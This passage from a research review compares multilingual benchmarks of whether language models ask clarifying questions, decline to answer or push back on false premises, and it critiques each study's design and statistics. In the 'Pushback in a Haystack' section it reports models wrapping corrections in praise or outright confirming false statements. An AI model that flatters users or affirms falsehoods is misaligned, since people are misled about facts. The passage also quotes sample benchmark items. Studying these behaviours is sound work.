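*ClarQ-LLM* (Gan, Li and colleagues, 2024) directly tests how well models ask clarifying questions. In each of its 310 tasks, the model has a conversation to find out what someone wants. In one, a customer orders garlic bread and a pizza. The model must learn the type of bread and the type and size of the pizza, and if the customer chooses pepperoni, it must also ask about the sauce. Another model plays the customer, using answers that people wrote in advance.

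A conversation succeeds only if the model obtains every necessary detail, and a lucky guess counts as a failure. Llama 3.1 405B succeeded about 60% of the time, GPT-4o 51% and people 85%. These figures may understate how well the models ask about each unclear point, because most tasks have four or more. A model that resolved each of four points 88% of the time, independently of the others, would complete 60% of the tasks. A person would need to resolve each point 96% of the time to complete 85%.

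Every task contains something to clear up, so the test can't detect a model that also asks when nothing is missing.

Four students wrote this test's conversations in Chinese, GPT-4 translated them into English, and a bilingual student corrected the translation. A native English speaker then checked that the conversations were clear and suited Western expectations. Most of the unclear points are missing details, which usually stay missing in translation, but some could still change. Chinese nouns don't have to show number, so a translator may have to choose between "a pizza" and "pizzas", which can settle how many the customer wants. Losing ambiguity this way would make the English version easier, which is the reverse of the usual problem.

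### Which languages each test can compare

| Test | Languages | Origin of the items | Clear items | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ellinger and Groh's conversations | English, French, Russian, Arabic, Chinese | English, then machine translation | Yes | Type of reply, including asking |
| Definitions of words with several senses | The same five | Each language's own words | No | Interpretation, with some credit for asking |
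| CHA-Gen | Chinese | Generated in Chinese, partly checked by people | Yes | Recognition, and interpretation through translation |
| CHAmbi | Chinese | Mostly from the internet | Yes | Recognition and interpretation |
| The 2025 Chinese benchmark | Chinese | Written, collected or generated in Chinese | Yes | Recognition and interpretation |
| ClarQ-LLM | Chinese, English | Chinese, then machine translation checked by people | No | Asking |

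Only the first and last of these give a model matching items in more than one language and test whether it asks for clarification. Ellinger and Groh's results can show that two models differ in how they handle a language, but the size of any one model's gap between languages remains doubtful until native speakers relabel the items. ClarQ-LLM could be used to compare success rates in Chinese and English, provided the simulated customer understands questions equally well in both, but not to compare how well a model separates ambiguous requests from clear ones.

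The Chinese-only tests can rank models in Chinese, but a low score on one of them doesn't show that a model handles ambiguity worse in Chinese than in English. Qwen2.5-14B had a *d′* of 0.04 in Su and Cardie's English test, while the values calculated from its rates on the Chinese tests are 0.56 for CHA-Gen and about −0.1 for CHAmbi. The model therefore seems to recognise ambiguity better in Chinese than in English if CHA-Gen is used, and slightly worse if CHAmbi is used. Qwen3-4B's macro-F1 score also varied between Chinese tests, from 30.5 on CHA-Gen to 50.2 on Wu and colleagues' benchmark. The tests use different sentences and prompts, and either difference can affect scores as much as the language does.

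A researcher could turn part of CHA-Gen into a comparison with English by finding structures that are ambiguous in both languages. "Imported aircraft engine" has the same two readings as *jinkou feiji yinqing*, and "small pet shop" is also ambiguous in the same way in both languages. The researcher would have to leave out the phrase about the cat, because no natural English wording means both "the cat that protects its owner" and "protect the owner's cat".

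## Declining to answer, hedging and pushing back across languages

Few tests give models the same ambiguous requests in several languages, but researchers have studied related behaviours more widely. A model can also raise a problem by declining to answer or by pushing back against a mistake. These replies suit different problems:

| Request | Problem | Helpful reply |
|---|---|---|
| "How many pupils did Moose Jaw's oldest school have in 1931?" | The model probably lacks the figure | Decline: "I don't have that number" |
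| "Why did Einstein win the Nobel Prize for relativity?" | The premise is false | Push back: "He won it mainly for explaining the photoelectric effect" |
| "What's the weather like in Georgia in May?" | Georgia is a country and an American state | Ask: "Do you mean the country or the state?" |

A clarifying question helps only with the request about Georgia, because it is the only one where the user has the missing information. Translation can easily remove the ambiguity in that request, because German, Russian and Chinese have different names for the country and the state. The request about the bat has the same weakness. The school's missing figure and the mistake about Einstein would survive translation into almost any language.

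Studies of declining and pushing back can therefore suggest that a model is less ready to raise problems in some languages, but not that it would miss a second reading. It also matters whether a difference between languages comes from the model's sensitivity or its threshold. None of these five studies separates the two, though some of their figures offer hints.

### Declining in 26 languages

In *Teaching LLMs to Abstain across Languages via Multilingual Feedback* (2024), Feng, Shi and colleagues tested whether models decline to answer when their answer would be wrong. They used multiple-choice questions from MMLU and from HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning, machine-translated from English into 26 languages. Eight were "high-resource" languages with a lot of training text, such as German and Chinese, 11 were mid-resource, and seven were "low-resource", such as Bengali and Nepali. The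 models, which included GPT-4 and Aya-13B, are now old.

Some existing methods use the probability a model assigns to its answer, ask it to state its confidence, or check whether it gives the same answer repeatedly. Feng and colleagues proposed another:

1. The model answers the question.
2. It writes three paragraphs of feedback on that answer, each in a different language related to the language of the question.
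3. It reads the feedback and judges whether the answer is right. If not, it declines.

They scored each method by "abstain accuracy", the share of questions on which the model either kept a right answer or declined to give a wrong one. These are some of the MMLU results:

| Model and method | High-resource languages | Low-resource languages |
|---|---|---|
| Aya-13B, stated confidence | 61.3% | 48.6% |
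| Aya-13B, feedback in related languages | 63.1% | 63.5% |
| GPT-4, feedback in related languages | 78.5% | 67.8% |

Aya's stated confidence was nearly useless in low-resource languages because the model gave the same number, such as 0.8, for almost every question. Feedback in related languages did better, with an abstain accuracy of 63.5%, but declining every question would have scored about 66%. The 66% can be derived from the "effective reliability" that Feng and colleagues report, which is the share of questions a model answers correctly minus the share it answers wrongly. Subtracting effective reliability from abstain accuracy gives the share of questions on which the model's answer, given or withheld, was wrong, and a model that declined every question would have an abstain accuracy equal to that share.

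Abstain accuracy is also hard to compare across languages because it depends on how often the model would be wrong. Suppose a model declines 84% of the questions it would get wrong and 50% of those it would get right. It scores 64% in a language where it would get 40% of questions wrong and 72% in one where it would get 66% wrong, even though its sensitivity and threshold are the same in both.

The model's most common error was giving a wrong answer in high-resource languages and withholding a right one in low-resource languages. This suggests that it had a lower threshold for declining in low-resource languages, though its sensitivity may also have differed. Feng and colleagues consider the extra caution desirable, which is reasonable when a model is wrong more often.

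The gap between high- and low-resource languages was largest in subjects such as American history and smallest in subjects such as physics. Feng and colleagues attribute this to culture, but machine translation may also be less accurate for questions about American institutions than for questions about physics. Abstain accuracy counts declining as correct whether the model lacks the knowledge or translation has garbled the question, so it can't separate the two causes.

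### Whether to use the feedback

Feedback can mislead a model. In one Chinese example, a model correctly answered a question about collective security, but one of its three paragraphs of feedback said the answer was wrong. Sun, Zuo and colleagues (2025), in *CausalAbstain*, proposed a test for deciding when to use such feedback. The model judges its answer three times without feedback and three times with it, which gives two quantities:

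direct effect = JSD(verdicts without feedback, coin toss)

indirect effect = JSD(verdicts with feedback, verdicts without feedback)

The Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD) measures how different two probability distributions are. The direct effect is large when the model gives the same verdict every time, and the indirect effect is large when feedback changes the verdicts. The method uses the feedback only if the indirect effect is larger, and then takes a majority vote. In the multilingual version, if feedback passes this test in any language, the model takes a majority vote over the verdicts from all the feedback languages.

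In eight languages, this version performed best in four of six model-dataset combinations. With GPT-4o, it scored 73.8% on MMLU, compared with 72.5% for Feng and colleagues' method.

However, under the published formulas, the test can't change the final decision. If feedback turns a majority for "right" into a majority for "wrong", it has moved the verdicts past a coin toss, which is halfway between the two. The indirect effect must then be larger, so the method uses the feedback. If the majority stays the same, the decision is the same with or without the feedback. Always voting on the verdicts with feedback would therefore give the same results as the method.

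Sun and colleagues tried this simpler rule. On HellaSwag, it scored the same as the full method in 11 of 16 model-language combinations. The differences in the other five may come from unclear verdicts or implementation details. The improvement over the earlier method probably comes mostly from voting on many verdicts.

Both studies used translated versions of the same two tests, so neither shows how well models decline to answer questions that Bengali or Nepali speakers would naturally ask.

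### Choosing "unknown" in Indian languages

*BharatBBQ* (Tomar, Sahoo and Bhattacharyya, 2025) tests social bias with questions that the accompanying text doesn't always answer. In one item, someone sees a grandfather and grandson walking slowly and drives them home. The question is "Who was struggling to walk home?", and the options are the grandfather, the grandson and "Unknown". "Unknown" is correct unless the text later says which of them was struggling.

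Tomar and colleagues call the shorter text ambiguous, but the question has only one reading. The text lacks a fact needed to answer it, and the only helpful question the model could ask is the one the user has just asked. The test is therefore closer to a test of declining to answer than of asking for clarification.

Choosing "Unknown" is also easier than asking a clarifying question unprompted. With "Unknown" among the listed options, the model can see that it need not pick a person, and a random guess is right a third of the time. To ask a useful question, a model has to hold back an answer without that cue, identify what is unclear and write a question in the user's language that would resolve it. A model that does well on BharatBBQ might therefore still never ask users clarifying questions.

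The benchmark has 49,108 examples in each of eight languages: English, Hindi, Marathi, Bengali, Tamil, Telugu, Odia and Assamese. The five small models in the main comparison, including Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B, generally did worse when "Unknown" was correct than when the text gave the answer.

When the text gave the answer, all five models did best in English. When it didn't, some did poorly in English, and Llama rarely chose "Unknown" in that language. Tomar and colleagues suggest that models learn more stereotypes from English text. Alternatively, the models may choose "Unknown" more readily in Indian languages whether or not the text gives the answer. To tell these explanations apart, we would need to know how often each model chose "Unknown" when the text gave the answer, which the paper doesn't report separately.

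Tomar and colleagues used machine translation to put the English examples into the other seven languages and then back into English. They kept a translation if its similarity to the original scored above 0.75, and had a person review the rest. Two people per language also rated samples of the accepted translations, and the average scores for fluency and meaning were all at least 4.4 out of 5.

As with *chamgadar*, back-translation could still hide a problem. If the text mentions a man and a woman, the feminine verb in *Kaun ro rahi thi?* ("Who was crying?") points to the woman, but the English back-translation doesn't show this.

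### Pushing back in five languages

*Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) studied how models respond to false statements in English, German, Chinese, Hindi and Yoruba. The researchers turned MMLU questions into statements such as "Beijing is the capital of Japan". Each of the 179 questions in each language produced one true statement and three false ones, for a total of 537 false statements per language.

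They put each statement into three kinds of request. The first asked whether the statement was true. In the second, a student preparing for an exam asked for related search terms, and in the third, a professor asked for academic papers. The student and professor sometimes said where the statement came from, such as a textbook or a friend. This design resembles Su and Cardie's comparison between judging and answering, because a model may reject a statement when asked to check it but accept it when asked for help.

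Seven models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, answered the requests. The researchers labelled phrases within each reply instead of giving the whole reply one label:

| Type of phrase | Example |
|---|---|
| Explicit refutation | "is false" |
| Indirect pushback | "is increasingly viewed as an oversimplification" |
| Praise | "excellent and insightful" |
| Confirmation | "validates your finding" |

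Across the models and languages, 65.3% of the replies to students and professors contained some pushback. Many were hard to interpret because they combined pushback with praise or confirmation, which usually came first. These mixed replies made up 29.4% of all replies and 60.1% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's. Models also pushed back less when a statement was attributed to a textbook rather than a friend.

When models pushed back in Hindi, Chinese or Yoruba, they usually did so only indirectly. Four of the seven models explicitly refuted statements less often in these languages than in English. The researchers note that this fits a common description of the cultures of people who speak them as more indirect. But five of the seven used the most praise in Hindi, which surprised the researchers because studies describe praise in South Asia as more restrained. Cultural norms therefore explain these results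 only partly, at best.

Models may also hedge more in Yoruba because they are less sure of the facts, in which case the hedging is appropriate. The Hindi results are further complicated because the researchers used a new Hindi translation of MMLU by Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the models they were testing. They replaced the supposedly professional translation because Hindi speakers on the team thought it read like an old machine translation.

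Two native speakers of each language labelled 200 lines of replies, 1,000 in total. Annotators for languages other than English started with the lead annotator's labels for an English translation and corrected them. For example, the two German annotators did not accept *praxisnah* ("practical") as praise. Starting from the same labels may have raised agreement. Cohen's kappa between the two annotators was 0.82 for English and 0.89 for Yoruba.

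Gemini 3.5 Flash then labelled the full set of replies. Its average agreement with the native speakers was 0.78 in English and 0.67 in Yoruba. Agreement on indirect pushback was lower, at about 0.68 in English and 0.57 in Yoruba. Some of the apparent difference in indirectness could therefore come from the labelling.

Pushback against a true statement is a false alarm, so the true statements would make it possible to measure sensitivity, but the paper does not report it for each language. It reports that starting a model's output with "Wait a minute", in English or translated, could increase pushback against false statements, in some cases with more false alarms. The effect may therefore come at least partly from a lower threshold for pushing back.

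### Whether readers notice

Pushback is useful only if the reader notices it. The replies to students and professors averaged 46.7 lines, and only two or three of those lines contained pushback. To see how people understood the replies, the researchers recruited 100 speakers each of English, German and Chinese. They left out Hindi and Yoruba because the models' replies in those languages didn't consistently sound natural.

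Each person saw five false statements and rated their accuracy before and after reading a model's reply. The researchers hid the purpose of the study by asking people to choose useful search terms from the reply. Each person saw only one type of reply: explicit refutation, indirect pushback, affirmation followed by indirect pushback, or affirmation alone.

In English and German, only explicit refutation reliably made people rate the false statements as less accurate. Even then, many people were not convinced:

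| Type of reply | English: ratings of "inaccurate" afterwards | German: ratings of "inaccurate" afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Indirect pushback | 28.7% | 28.6% |
| Explicit refutation | 46.7% | 43.8% |

The explicit replies contained several refutations, while the indirect ones had at most two lines of pushback. People may therefore have noticed the explicit replies partly because they contained more pushback.

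In Chinese, only affirmation followed by indirect pushback had a significant effect. This doesn't show that Chinese speakers prefer gentle corrections, because the Chinese participants had more education on average, and the statements and replies differed between languages. The result could also be due to chance, since there were about 25 people per type of reply in each language.

A clarifying question in the middle of a long reply could go unnoticed in the same way. A coder looking for questions would count it, but the user might never answer it. Testers should therefore record both whether and where a question appears, especially if replies are longer in some languages.

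### Claude's replies in six languages

*Cross-Lingual Response Consistency in Large Language Models* (Baluta, 2026) compared replies from Claude Sonnet 4.6 in English, French, German, Italian, Romanian and Spanish. Baluta sent 12 prompts three times in each language, which gave 216 replies. Software measured features such as length, and Baluta, an experienced language examiner proficient in all six languages, judged the style of a selection of replies.

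French replies were the longest, averaging 266 words, and German replies were the shortest, averaging 205. French replies used lists 75% of the time, compared with 64% for German and Romanian. When prompted about emotional support, Claude suggested professional help in every language but gave a helpline number only in German.

One prompt was deliberately ambiguous: "They said it would be better if we didn't come. What should we do?" It doesn't say who "they" are or what the event is. According to Baluta, Claude asked for clarification before giving advice in all three German replies. The English replies also pointed out the ambiguity, but in a warmer tone. The French replies offered reflective guidance without treating the ambiguity as an obstacle. The Italian and Romanian replies went straight to practical advice, though the Romanian ones briefly noted that the answer depended on the context.

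The paper contradicts itself about Spanish. In the results section, the Spanish replies are described as adopting one interpretation without saying so, but in the discussion they are described as setting out several and asking for more context. Nobody else rated the replies, so there is no second set of labels to check against.

Baluta thinks the differences reflect how people communicate in each language, such as a German preference for precision. The sample is too small to support this. If Claude asked for clarification half the time in every language, there would be a 12.5% chance that it asked in all three attempts in a given language, and about a 55% chance that it did so in at least one of the six. The three German replies are compatible with a true asking rate of about 29% to 100%.

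Without a clear version of the prompt, the study also couldn't show whether Claude recognises ambiguity better in German or just asks more questions.
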